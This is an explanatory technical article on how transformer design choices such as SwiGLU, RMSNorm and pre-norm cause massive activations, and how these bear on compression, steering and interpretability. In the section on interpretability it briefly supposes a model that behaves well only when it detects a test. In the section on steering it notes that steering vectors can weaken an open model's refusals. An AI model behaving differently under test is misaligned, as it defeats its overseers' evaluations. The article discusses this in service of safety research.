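# How architecture choices made for capability affect a model's later safety properties

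## The parts of a transformer and the safety properties at stake

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all such models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. A model's architecture specifies which operations run, in what order, and on vectors of what size. Training then sets the weights, the numbers used in those operations. Developers choose the architecture before training and judge it by speed, training stability and loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Most safety work begins after the model is finished, so researchers must work with whatever internal vectors the architecture and training produced.

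The feed-forward layer, which processes each token on its own, is one example. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several new functions for this layer. One of them, SwiGLU, multiplies two projections of the layer's input after applying a smooth function, Swish, to one of them. It lowered the loss at equal size and compute. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Other developers adopted SwiGLU, including Meta for its Llama models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, later linked SwiGLU to massive activations, which are values several orders of magnitude above the normal range. In Llama 2 7B (7 billion parameters), these appear in a few dimensions of a few tokens, usually including the first token. Sun and colleagues found that one or two early SwiGLU layers inject them, because the multiplication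 can in effect square an input that points in a particular direction.

SwiGLU is only one cause of the large activations, however, and the rest of the layer also contributes. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch that differed only in the feed-forward layer. The largest activation reached 3,818 with SwiGLU and 3,369 with GELU, the older function that SwiGLU displaced. Both models had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, the exponential of the loss) of 10.1. Going back to GELU would therefore leave most of the problem in place.

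### One token through a layer

The model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table. In Llama 2 7B the vector has 4,096 entries. It then goes through 32 layers, each made of two blocks: an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the token's vector before block $i$ and $F_i$ is what the block computes. The running vector is called the residual stream. Since it is a sum, anything a block adds stays there until a later block adds the opposite. Designers of deep networks adopted additive connections before the transformer existed. They did so for stability, because the error signal that adjusts the weights can travel back along the sum to the early layers without passing through every block. These connections are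 still nearly universal, but the use of a single stream no longer is. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Raschka's running catalogue of open models, lists several from the second half of 2026 that keep four parallel streams and mix them, including Tencent's Hy4 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

A sum over dozens of blocks can grow, so transformers rescale the vector at set points. The original method was LayerNorm. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

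$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication entry by entry. RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and the shift, and divides by the root-mean-square size of the vector:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma \odot \frac{h}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j h_j^2}}$$

Without their learned parameters, LayerNorm maps the vector (4, 0, 2, 2) to roughly (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0), and RMSNorm maps it to roughly (1.63, 0, 0.82, 0.82). Here RMSNorm changes only the vector's length, while LayerNorm also changes its direction.

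Developers switched from LayerNorm to RMSNorm for speed. According to *Bug or Feature$^2$* (2026), Zhang and Sennrich, who introduced RMSNorm in 2019, reported that subtracting the mean did little for quality and took noticeable compute. Most open-weight language models since 2023 have followed them, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families. RMSNorm may also help models learn slightly better. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues changed one component at a time in a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute each version needed to reach the same loss. RMSNorm improved training efficiency by 9% over LayerNorm.

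Where the normalization sits has mattered more than which one it is. The 2017 transformer normalized the stream itself after every addition, an arrangement known as post-norm. Pre-norm gives each block a normalized copy of the stream and adds the block's output to the stream unnormalized:

$$\text{post-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = \mathrm{Norm}\big(h_i + F_i(h_i)\big)$$

$$\text{pre-norm:}\quad h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i)\big)$$

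Post-norm resets the residual stream to the same size at every layer, but pre-norm does not. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) uses the standard approximation that, under pre-norm, the stream grows with depth at the start of training. Under this approximation, attention changes the stream by a smaller fraction in deeper layers, and the vectors of different tokens become alike more slowly than under post-norm.

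Developers moved to pre-norm for stability. Raschka (2025) recounts that GPT-2 made it popular, and that Xiong and colleagues showed in 2020 that it gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training and does not need the careful learning-rate warm-up that post-norm does. Pre-norm also did better in *SiameseNorm* (2026). In a cautious run on 100 billion tokens, post-norm finished with a higher perplexity than pre-norm (12.61 against 11.21), and in another setting its training diverged, or broke down. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the efficiency gain from the move to pre-norm at 87%, by far the largest gain they report for normalization. Pre-norm may not keep its advantage at every size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that it scaled better over the range tested, but one way of extrapolating the fitted curves has post-norm overtaking it at larger sizes.

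Pre-norm is still the usual starting point for open models in 2026, often with additions. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream, but doesn't normalize the block's input. Google's Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 normalize both the input and the output, which is called sandwich normalization. Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 and Domyn Edge, both from October 2026, do the same. In all of these models the stream stays unnormalized, as in plain pre-norm, but normalizing the output limits how much a block can add at once.

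The attention block comes first in the layer. It contains several heads, and each head multiplies the normalized vector of every token by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. For token $t$, the head compares its query with the keys of all tokens up to and including $t$, turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, and averages the values:

$$a_{ts} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,v_s$$

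A head's attention weights are positive and add up to one, so the head has to put its full weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs, and the block adds the result to the residual stream.

Transformers replaced recurrent networks such as the LSTM because they train faster and reach lower loss. Recurrent networks read tokens one after another, while a transformer can process all positions of a training text in parallel. Transformers also use compute more efficiently. Gundlach and colleagues found a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at an easy loss target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one. Most open models of 2026 still use softmax attention, though some no longer use it in every layer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 uses it in 24 of 93 layers and, in the other 69, a linear form without the softmax, which needs less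 compute. Gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned, input-dependent factor, has also spread. Eight of the eleven models dated November 2026 in Raschka's gallery use it in at least some layers.

The feed-forward block takes the stream after that addition, normalizes it again, and works on each token separately. In the original version it expands the input $x$ with one matrix, sets the negative entries to zero (the ReLU function), and shrinks the result with a second matrix:

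$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{ReLU}}(x) = W_2\,\max(0,\,W_1x)$$

Each entry of the expanded vector is a neuron. GELU and Swish put smooth curves in place of ReLU's sharp corner. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ for the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$, they are

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = z\,\sigma(z)$$

SwiGLU adds a third matrix and a multiplication:

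$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x) \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

Shazeer offset the extra matrix by cutting the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, and trained every version for the same 524,288 steps. The loss on held-out text was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.679 for GELU and 1.683 for plain Swish, so the smooth curves alone brought no gain. SwiGLU reached 1.636, and a version that multiplies the two projections without a curve reached 1.648, so the multiplication accounts for most of the improvement.

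*The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) describes the theoretical reasons why gating helps as poorly understood. Queiruga, in *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$*, proposes that a product of two projections contains a squared term, which makes the error fall faster as the network grows. If that is right, the property that lowers the loss is closely related to the one that lets a SwiGLU layer produce massive activations. Gundlach and colleagues measured a modest gain, a 1.17-fold improvement in training efficiency over GELU. According to Queiruga, gated functions of this family nonetheless dominate frontier language models. One exception from 2026 is NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, whose feed-forward blocks use a squared ReLU and no gate.

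A model's architecture is hard to change after training, and developers who build on the model inherit it. Fireworks, for instance, built Ember-1 on Kimi K3 and kept its architecture (Raschka, 2026, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*).

### Four properties of the finished model

The first property, the presence of outliers, can affect safety indirectly, although a model with enormous internal values can still behave well. Outliers are either massive activations, which occur at only a few tokens, or outlier features, which are fixed dimensions of the residual stream that are unusually large for almost all tokens. Operators often compress a model before deploying it by storing its numbers with fewer bits, and extreme values make this harder to do accurately. The compressed model may then differ from the one the developer tested for safety. Outliers can also interfere with tools that read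 or edit the residual stream.

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps its intended behaviour on inputs chosen to break it. An attacker might give an image classifier a photograph with changes too slight for a person to notice, or give a chatbot a prompt written to get around its refusals. Ordinary testing gives little assurance of robustness, because an attacker looks for the rare input that works and can then use it repeatedly.

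A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations at run time to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse more often or flatter less. Steerability is how reliably the vector produces the intended change without damaging the output. Steering appeals to developers because it needs no retraining and they can adjust it after release. Its value depends on its side effects, and a vector that works on most prompts but has the opposite effect on the rest is a poor safeguard. High steerability can also be a risk, because anyone with an open model's weights can use the same technique to weaken its refusals.

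Interpretability is how far people can understand a model's computation from its weights and activations. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to test, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass them. Examining the computation could in principle expose such a model. The main obstacle is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, so individual neurons don't have a single meaning. The choice of feed-forward function directly affects interpretability because it determines what each neuron computes.

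### Grades of evidence

The evidence linking components to these properties varies widely in strength. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from matched ablations, which compare trained models that differ in only one design choice. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) reports a typical example, in which models with 223 million parameters ended training with a loss of 1.865 using the standard feed-forward layer and 1.806 using SwiGLU. The SwiGLU and GELU runs by Sun and colleagues are matched ablations for outliers. Such experiments require a training run for each variant, so most are small, and their results can depend on the rest of the design. Gundlach and colleagues found that the separate gains from four post-2017 changes multiply to 3.55, but reverting all four together lost only a factor of 1.33.

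Comparing finished models is much cheaper but provides much weaker evidence. Llama and Gemma models differ in normalization, but also in training data, tokenizer, optimizer settings and later fine-tuning, and Raschka points out that developers often document these poorly. The same problem can arise within a single release. The OLMo 2 team reported steadier training after moving the normalization layers, but their plot combines this move with the normalization of queries and keys, so it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

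A theorem has no such confounds. Sun and colleagues prove that after RMSNorm, before the learned scale, no entry of a $d$-dimensional vector can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in size, whatever the input. This holds for every model that uses RMSNorm, trained or untrained. For Llama 2 7B, the bound is 64. A theorem's weak point is usually its assumptions. For example, Xiong and colleagues' result on gradients concerns the start of training, and a trained model may have moved far from those conditions.

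Arithmetic inference starts from a formula or a measured number and works out what should follow. For example, an 8-bit integer format has about 255 usable levels. If one scale has to cover −3,818 to 3,818, neighbouring levels are about 30 apart, and an ordinary activation of 1 rounds to zero. The arithmetic is correct, but engineers can avoid this rounding by giving different tokens separate scales or keeping the outliers at higher precision. Even where the rounding does happen, researchers have to test the model to find out whether it refuses fewer harmful requests as a result.

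## How feed-forward layers and normalization produce outlier activations

In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, a massive activation usually arises at the first token in layer 2 and disappears in layer 31. Sun and colleagues traced it by recording the three largest entries of the residual stream after each of the model's 64 blocks. Before layer 2's feed-forward block, the first token's vector is about as large as any other. That block adds extreme values to a few of the vector's dimensions. Later blocks change those dimensions by amounts two to three orders of magnitude smaller, so the values stay almost the same through the middle of the network. The feed-forward block of layer 31 then cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the values arise in layer 7 and disappear in the last two layers.

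Whether a token produces a massive activation depends far more on its position than on its meaning. Sun and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first place, and 31,887 produced a massive activation. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose vectors had hardly changed during training. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head gives it a weight of 1, and the attention block multiplies its vector by the same matrix in every prompt. That multiplication turns almost any token's vector towards one direction, which the feed-forward block then amplifies. The same thing sometimes happens to periods and newlines, because many heads in the early layers make them attend mostly to themselves.

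Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found the same sudden jump in one early layer across several model families. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-4B, adds no special start token, so the jump can't come from a peculiar starting vector. The RMSNorm before the feed-forward block contributes too in this model. Its learned scale is large in the dimensions where the first token's vector is concentrated, so that vector comes out of the normalization larger than the other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward block then does most of the amplifying.

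### How a SwiGLU block squares its input

The amplification follows from the formula for SwiGLU. Let $g_i$ and $u_i$ be the $i$-th rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$, written as vectors, and let $D_{ki}$ be an entry of $W_{\text{down}}$. For a normalized input $x$, output dimension $k$ of the block is

$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{Swish}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$$

For large positive $z$, Swish returns almost exactly its input: Swish(5) is 4.97. Sun and colleagues checked that this approximation fits the tokens in question. In the blocks that create and cancel massive activations, applying Swish hardly changed the length or direction of the gate vector $W_{\text{gate}}x$. Dropping Swish gives

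$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^\top U_k\,x, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top$$

The input now appears twice in every term, so doubling it quadruples the output. Only the symmetric part of the matrix, $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, affects the result, and a symmetric matrix splits the expression into a sum of squared projections, each multiplied by an eigenvalue. In most output dimensions no eigenvalue stands out. In the few dimensions that carry massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If $s$ is its unit eigenvector and $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and $x$, then

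$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\,\cos^2\theta$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm gives every vector the length $\sqrt d$, apart from the learned scale, which Sun and colleagues fold into the weights. In Llama 2 7B, $d$ is 4,096, so an input pointing exactly along $s$ gives $4{,}096\,\lambda_k$. For an input in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/4{,}096$, so this term is only about $\lambda_k$. The block therefore has little effect on most tokens but greatly enlarges the few that line up with $s$.

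The same formula explains why the affected dimensions always spike together and in nearly fixed proportions. They share almost the same eigenvector and differ mainly in their eigenvalues. For these output dimensions, $W_{\text{down}}$ also has a few abnormally large entries, and the neurons they belong to have nearly parallel rows $g_i$ and $u_i$, so each of these neurons comes close to squaring a single projection.

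Massive activations can arise without this squaring, since the peak with GELU was almost as large as with SwiGLU. Sun and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model whose feed-forward block was a single linear layer, and another with attention blocks in place of all feed-forward blocks. Their activations peaked at 688 and 637, respectively. In those models the large values built up over many layers, whereas SwiGLU and GELU can produce them in one. So the feed-forward design mostly determines how many layers the extreme values take to form.

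### What RMSNorm does with a very large value

The next block receives the extreme value only after normalization. Take a vector of 4,096 entries, all equal to 1 except one, which is 3,000. Its root-mean-square size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{3{,}000^2 + 4{,}095}{4{,}096}} \approx 46.9$$

RMSNorm divides every entry by this number. The ordinary entries shrink to about 0.02, and the large one becomes about 64, almost exactly the upper bound $\sqrt{4{,}096}$. If the large entry had been 1 as well, the ordinary entries would have stayed at 1. The one large entry shrinks the other 4,095 by a factor of 47, and together they make up 0.05% of the vector's squared length.

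This removes most of the differences between such tokens. If a second vector had the same entry of 3,000 but −1 everywhere else, its cosine similarity to the first would still be 0.999. Sun and colleagues measured similarities close to 1 between the real tokens that carry massive activations in Llama 2 7B. The attention heads then get nearly the same vector from each of these tokens, whatever the text, so they can easily form attention sinks.

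Once the entry is large enough, further growth barely changes the normalized vector. Raising the entry from 3,000 to 12,000 moves its normalized value only from 63.98 to 64.00. The ordinary entries shrink again, from 0.02 to 0.005, but they were already negligible. Because the large entry's exact size has little effect on the model's predictions, details of training can change it a lot.

### Matched ablations at 7 billion parameters

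Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models on 100 billion tokens each, changing one component at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Perplexity | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, QK variant | 10.0 | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 153 |
| GELU feed-forward block | 10.1 | 3,369 |
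| Linear feed-forward block | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention in place of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 637 |

Changing the normalization lowered the peak by a factor of 7 to 40 without raising perplexity, whereas changing the feed-forward block either left the peak almost as high or made the model clearly worse.

With sandwich normalization, a block can write a value in the thousands to the residual stream in one step only if the learned scale of its output normalization is large. The QK variant keeps this output normalization but normalizes the input only where the attention block computes queries and keys. Activations in this variant peaked at 92, so Sun and colleagues concluded that the extreme values arise mainly because they influence queries and keys.

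Dynamic Tanh removes normalization in the usual sense. It applies the same kind of S-shaped curve to each entry separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learned. The curve flattens at ±1, so if $\alpha$ is near 1, an entry of 3,000 comes out about as large as an entry of 30. More importantly, each entry is transformed independently, so growing the large entry in the example above would no longer shrink the other 4,095.

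Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations are a by-product of pre-norm and that developers can remove them without harming the model. Their figures support this for one model size and one training recipe, with one run per design.

### Outliers as a way to rescale other values

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and its academic partners, argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers are useful and that removing them without a substitute harms training. They focus mainly on outlier features, which they call residual sinks. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, dimension 1423 is unusually large for most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first token, so the same dimension can hold both an outlier feature and a massive activation. Outlier features can also occur without prominent massive activations. In Qwen3-Next, the largest residual value is only 38.5,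 yet dimension 1572 is persistently larger than the others.

Qiu and colleagues propose that such a dimension works as a scaling device. Increasing one entry shrinks all the others, as in the RMSNorm example, and RMSNorm's learned scale can then shrink the large entry before it reaches the next block. In one model they trained, that scale was close to 1 for most dimensions but fell as low as 0.004 for the outlier dimension. A scale of 0.004 would reduce the normalized 64 in the example to 0.26, while the ordinary entries would stay 47 times smaller than before.

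They also prove a bound on this effect. Let $r$ be the size of the outlier entry divided by the length of the whole vector $h$, let $\gamma_{\max}$ be the largest learned scale, and let the scale of the outlier dimension be at most $\epsilon$ times that. Then

$$\mathrm{RMS}\big(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)\big) \le \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{1 - r^2 + \epsilon^2 r^2}$$

With $\epsilon$ near zero, the bound is $0.87\,\gamma_{\max}$ when $r$ is 0.5 and $0.14\,\gamma_{\max}$ when $r$ is 0.99. A pre-norm network can thus weaken or strengthen a token's input to the next block by adjusting one dimension, even though normalization is supposed to keep the input's size constant. The theorem shows only that this is possible, so Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter variants on 120 billion tokens to test whether trained models need it. Some variants use gated attention, which lowers massive activations and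 leaves mainly the outlier features.

| Variant | Learning rate | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (pre-norm, SwiGLU) | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Residual stream clipped at 100 | 0.0043 | diverged | diverged |
| Residual stream clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Sigmoid GLU | 0.0043 | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| Gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
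| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 0.0043 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, sigmoid GLU | 0.0043 | 800 | 1.955 |
| Gated attention, Dynamic Tanh | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated attention, Dynamic Tanh with a gate | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated attention, PreAffine | 0.0043 | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm, sigmoid GLU | 0.0043 | 280 | 1.948 |

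Clipping, the bluntest of these interventions, caps every entry of the residual stream at a fixed size. On the plain baseline, a cap of 100 made training diverge. With gated attention, the model trained to the end even with a cap of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues infer that most of the instability comes from disturbing the outliers that attention depends on, and that outlier features make a smaller contribution of their own. The divergence is hard to explain if the outliers are useless. The 0.003 increase is much weaker evidence for the separate contribution, since the table gives one loss per variant and no spread across random seeds.

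Sigmoid GLU, which predates SwiGLU, uses the logistic function $\sigma$ in place of Swish. Because $\sigma$ stays between 0 and 1, the gate can't keep growing along with the other projection, which prevents the squaring described earlier. Replacing SwiGLU with sigmoid GLU lowered the peak activation from 6,000 to 1,300 but raised the loss by 0.011. When both used gated attention, sigmoid GLU's loss was 0.002 lower than SwiGLU's. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest that SwiGLU's advantage comes largely from its ability to produce outliers. If so, a developer who gives the network another way to rescale its values could use a feed-forward function that produces smaller outliers without increasing the loss.

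They built two such alternatives. PreAffine multiplies the vector by a learned scale before RMSNorm as well as after:

$$\mathrm{PreAffine}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda \odot x)$$

An entry of ordinary size in the residual stream can then become an outlier inside the normalization. This happened during training, when the first scale in one dimension grew to 7.19 and the second shrank to 0.06. PreAffine cut the peak from 2,800 to 640, but mostly by moving the large values from the stream into the computation of the norm.

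GatedNorm supplies the rescaling directly. After an ordinary RMSNorm with output $y$, a small network computes a factor between 0 and 1 for every dimension and multiplies $y$ by it:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{Swish}(W_1 y)\big) \odot y$$

The matrix $W_1$ compresses the vector to 16 numbers and $W_2$ expands it again, so the gates add only 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the 2-billion-parameter model. With the gates, the peak fell from 2,800 to 430 and the loss from 1.957 to 1.951. The learned scale furthest from 1 after normalization was 0.73, compared with 0.004 without the gate. The rescaling account would predict this change, since a dimension that no longer has to be huge no longer has to be suppressed afterwards.

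When GatedNorm's gate used a single factor for the whole vector, it lowered the outliers about as much as with one factor per dimension, but barely improved loss. Replacing the gate's sigmoid with tanh or an unbounded function made the outliers unstable, and in the single-factor version it made training diverge. GatedNorm slowed training of an eight-layer test model by 8.1% at a vector width of 2,048 and by 3.6% at a width of 8,192.

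Qiu and colleagues found that the benefit held up in larger mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. Adding GatedNorm to models with gated attention raised the average score over eleven benchmarks from 41.7 to 43.1 at 7 billion parameters and from 52.7 to 54.8 at 24 billion. In the 24-billion-parameter model, the score on one mathematics test rose by almost 9 points, which accounted for 0.8 of the 2.1-point gain in the average.

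Another experiment suggests that massive activations don't arise only because a transformer uses one residual stream for both intermediate work and prediction. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) split the stream in two, with one part for intermediate work and a protected part from which the model computes its prediction. In models with 160 and 290 million parameters, massive activations still formed in the protected part, though they were smaller than in a standard transformer and more concentrated on the first token.

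### Why Dynamic Tanh was free in one study and costly in the other

Both groups found that Dynamic Tanh nearly eliminates large activations, with peaks of 153 and 73, but they disagree about how it affects model performance. In Sun and colleagues' runs, perplexity fell from 10.1 to 10.0. Qiu and colleagues report a loss 0.259 higher than that of their gated-attention model. The loss is 0.252 higher than the plain baseline's, equivalent to a perplexity about 29% higher. For comparison, switching from ReLU to SwiGLU lowered Shazeer's loss by only 0.041.

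The two studies used similar amounts of text, 100 and 120 billion tokens, but their models differed in size (7 and 2 billion parameters), width (4,096 and 2,048) and training data. Two of the first study's four researchers, LeCun and Zhu, also co-wrote the paper that introduced Dynamic Tanh, so they may have known better how to set it up. The largest difference is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Sun and colleagues trained all their designs at 0.0003, while Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, about 14 times as high. Qiu and colleagues tried Dynamic Tanh at four rates from 0.0005 to 0.004, and without gates it converged only at the lowest.

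The 7-billion-parameter experiment stayed within the range of learning rates where Dynamic Tanh is stable, so it couldn't have revealed the instability. The comparison at that size looks fair, because the low learning rate did not handicap the RMSNorm baseline. When Sun and colleagues varied the standard model's learning rate, 0.0006 was best, with a perplexity of 10.0, and 0.0003 was almost as good.

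At 2 billion parameters, it is less clear how much of the gap comes from Dynamic Tanh itself. The Dynamic Tanh model's learning rate was 8.6 times lower than the baseline's, and too low a rate hurts any model. In Sun and colleagues' sweep, cutting the standard model's rate eightfold, from 0.0006 to 0.000075, raised its perplexity from 10.0 to 11.8, or 0.17 in loss. If the smaller model were equally sensitive, the low learning rate would explain about two thirds of the 0.252 gap. An RMSNorm run at 0.0005 would have settled this, but Qiu and colleagues' table doesn't include one.

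Their results with gates are better evidence that rescaling matters. With gated attention, Dynamic Tanh trained at a learning rate of 0.002, and adding a gate after each Dynamic Tanh layer lowered the loss at that rate from 2.041 to 1.969. The equivalent gate after RMSNorm lowered the loss by only 0.006. The gate helped twelve times as much in the Dynamic Tanh model, which had no other way for one dimension to rescale the others.

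Both accounts can be largely right. Outliers seem to perform a function in a standard pre-norm model, which explains why clipping them is harmful. Other components can perform the same function, which explains why sandwich normalization and GatedNorm removed most of the peak without hurting performance. Dynamic Tanh removes the function without replacing it. Whether this causes problems depends at least partly on how aggressively a developer wants to train. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge they don't know why networks need this kind of rescaling.

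### The part played by training

Architecture makes outliers possible, but the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, strongly influences their size. The clearest example is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When Sun and colleagues switched it off in their standard 7-billion-parameter model, the peak activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275, a larger change than any they got from replacing SwiGLU with GELU. Perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.4.

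McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, studied how weight decay affects massive activations in a model with 51 million parameters. Starting from a checkpoint where activations were near their maximum, they continued training with and without weight decay. The typical size of the activations kept rising without decay and fell with it. Across runs with different decay strengths $\lambda$, the massive activation's peak height varied roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay would halve it. They explain that the gradient keeps enlarging the weights that write to the outlier dimension while decay shrinks them, and the peak comes when the two effects are equal.

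The gradient alone would be too weak to maintain that balance. In the published Pythia models, McClendon and colleagues measured a growth force of about 0.0001, against a decay of 0.01. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, makes up the difference. It applies weight decay separately and divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's past size, so a small but steady gradient produces steps of normal size. After this division, the force on the outlier dimensions exceeded the decay, while the force on randomly chosen dimensions stayed near zero.

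Adam may also explain why the extreme values sit in single dimensions. Apart from the learned scales, the residual stream of an RMSNorm model has no preferred axes, so rotating all the vectors and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the predictions unchanged. Adam breaks this symmetry because it treats each coordinate separately. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, reviews earlier experiments that fit this explanation. Models trained with Adam developed strong outliers, those trained with plain gradient descent had far fewer, and rotating the training basis removed the outliers without hurting performance.

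*S2D* concludes that outliers are avoidable artifacts of the optimizer. This can be consistent with the rescaling account, because a rotation changes only how a vector's length is spread over its entries. It could turn one entry of 3,000 into 4,096 entries of about 47 without changing the vector's length or the number by which RMSNorm divides. Consistent with this, when McClendon and colleagues removed large dimensions one at a time, the gradient at the affected token depended on the vector's overall size and hardly at all on which dimension they had removed. Adam may therefore be the reason a single dimension carries the large value, while the network still benefits from having a long vector at that token.

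Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, offer a reason why a long vector might help during training. When many later tokens attend to the first one, the gradients from all of them flow back to it and add up. In the models they examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average of the other early tokens. RMSNorm weakens a gradient on the way back in proportion to the size of the vector it normalized:

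$$\|\nabla_x L\| \le \frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\,\|\nabla_y L\|$$

Here $x$ is the vector before normalization, $y$ is the result, and $L$ is the loss. In the earlier example, the root-mean-square size was 46.9, so the bound is 47 times tighter than for a vector of ordinary entries. A massive activation would then protect the rest of the network from an excessive gradient.

Chen, Lin and Yao tested this idea by changing only the backward pass. They damped the gradient that reaches the first token through the value vectors and left the formula for the model's output unchanged. In a model of 300 million parameters, massive activations shrank considerably, but attention sinks remained. So gradient pressure is one cause of massive activations, at least at that size. They do not rule out other causes, such as the data or the optimizer.

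Training conditions other than the optimizer can matter even more. When Sun and colleagues left the first 1,024 positions of each text out of the training loss, the peak activation rose tenfold, to 38,470, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. Longer training doesn't have a consistent effect. Sun and colleagues found that doubling the training text to 200 billion tokens halved the peak, to 1,848. McClendon and colleagues describe a rise followed by a fall, drawing on *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025), which tracked nine Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters over more than 150 checkpoints each.

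Which dimensions become outliers also depends partly on the random seed. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m with different seeds and found that no two versions shared any of their three strongest outlier dimensions. A tool that ignores or corrects particular dimensions would need new settings for every retrained model.

### Peak activations in open models

*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest activations in 24 open models from eight families, all run on the same 5,000 text samples. The maxima ranged from about a hundred to nearly 700,000.

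| Family | Peak activation in selected models |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 7,968 (1.5B); 13,248 (7B); 30,848 (32B) |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8,256 (7B); 22,144 (32B) |
| Qwen3 | 1,512 (30B mixture of experts); 35,328 (32B) |
| Qwen3.5 | 132 (35B mixture of experts); 956 (9B) |
| Gemma 2 | 1,656 (9B); 157,696 (27B) |
| Gemma 3 | 245,760 (4B); 696,320 (27B) |
| Ling-mini | 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens; 10,240 after 20 trillion |
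| gpt-oss | 43,008 (20B) |

The figures for Gemma 2, the smaller Gemma 3 and gpt-oss come from one representative layer, so the whole model's maximum may be higher. Within a family, larger models usually had larger peaks, but the differences between families were much greater. The two mixture-of-experts models had peaks 23 and 14 times lower than those of conventional models of similar size from the same families. Chen, Tian and colleagues regard this as a possible effect of the architecture, but comparing two pairs of finished models can't rule out differences in training as the cause.

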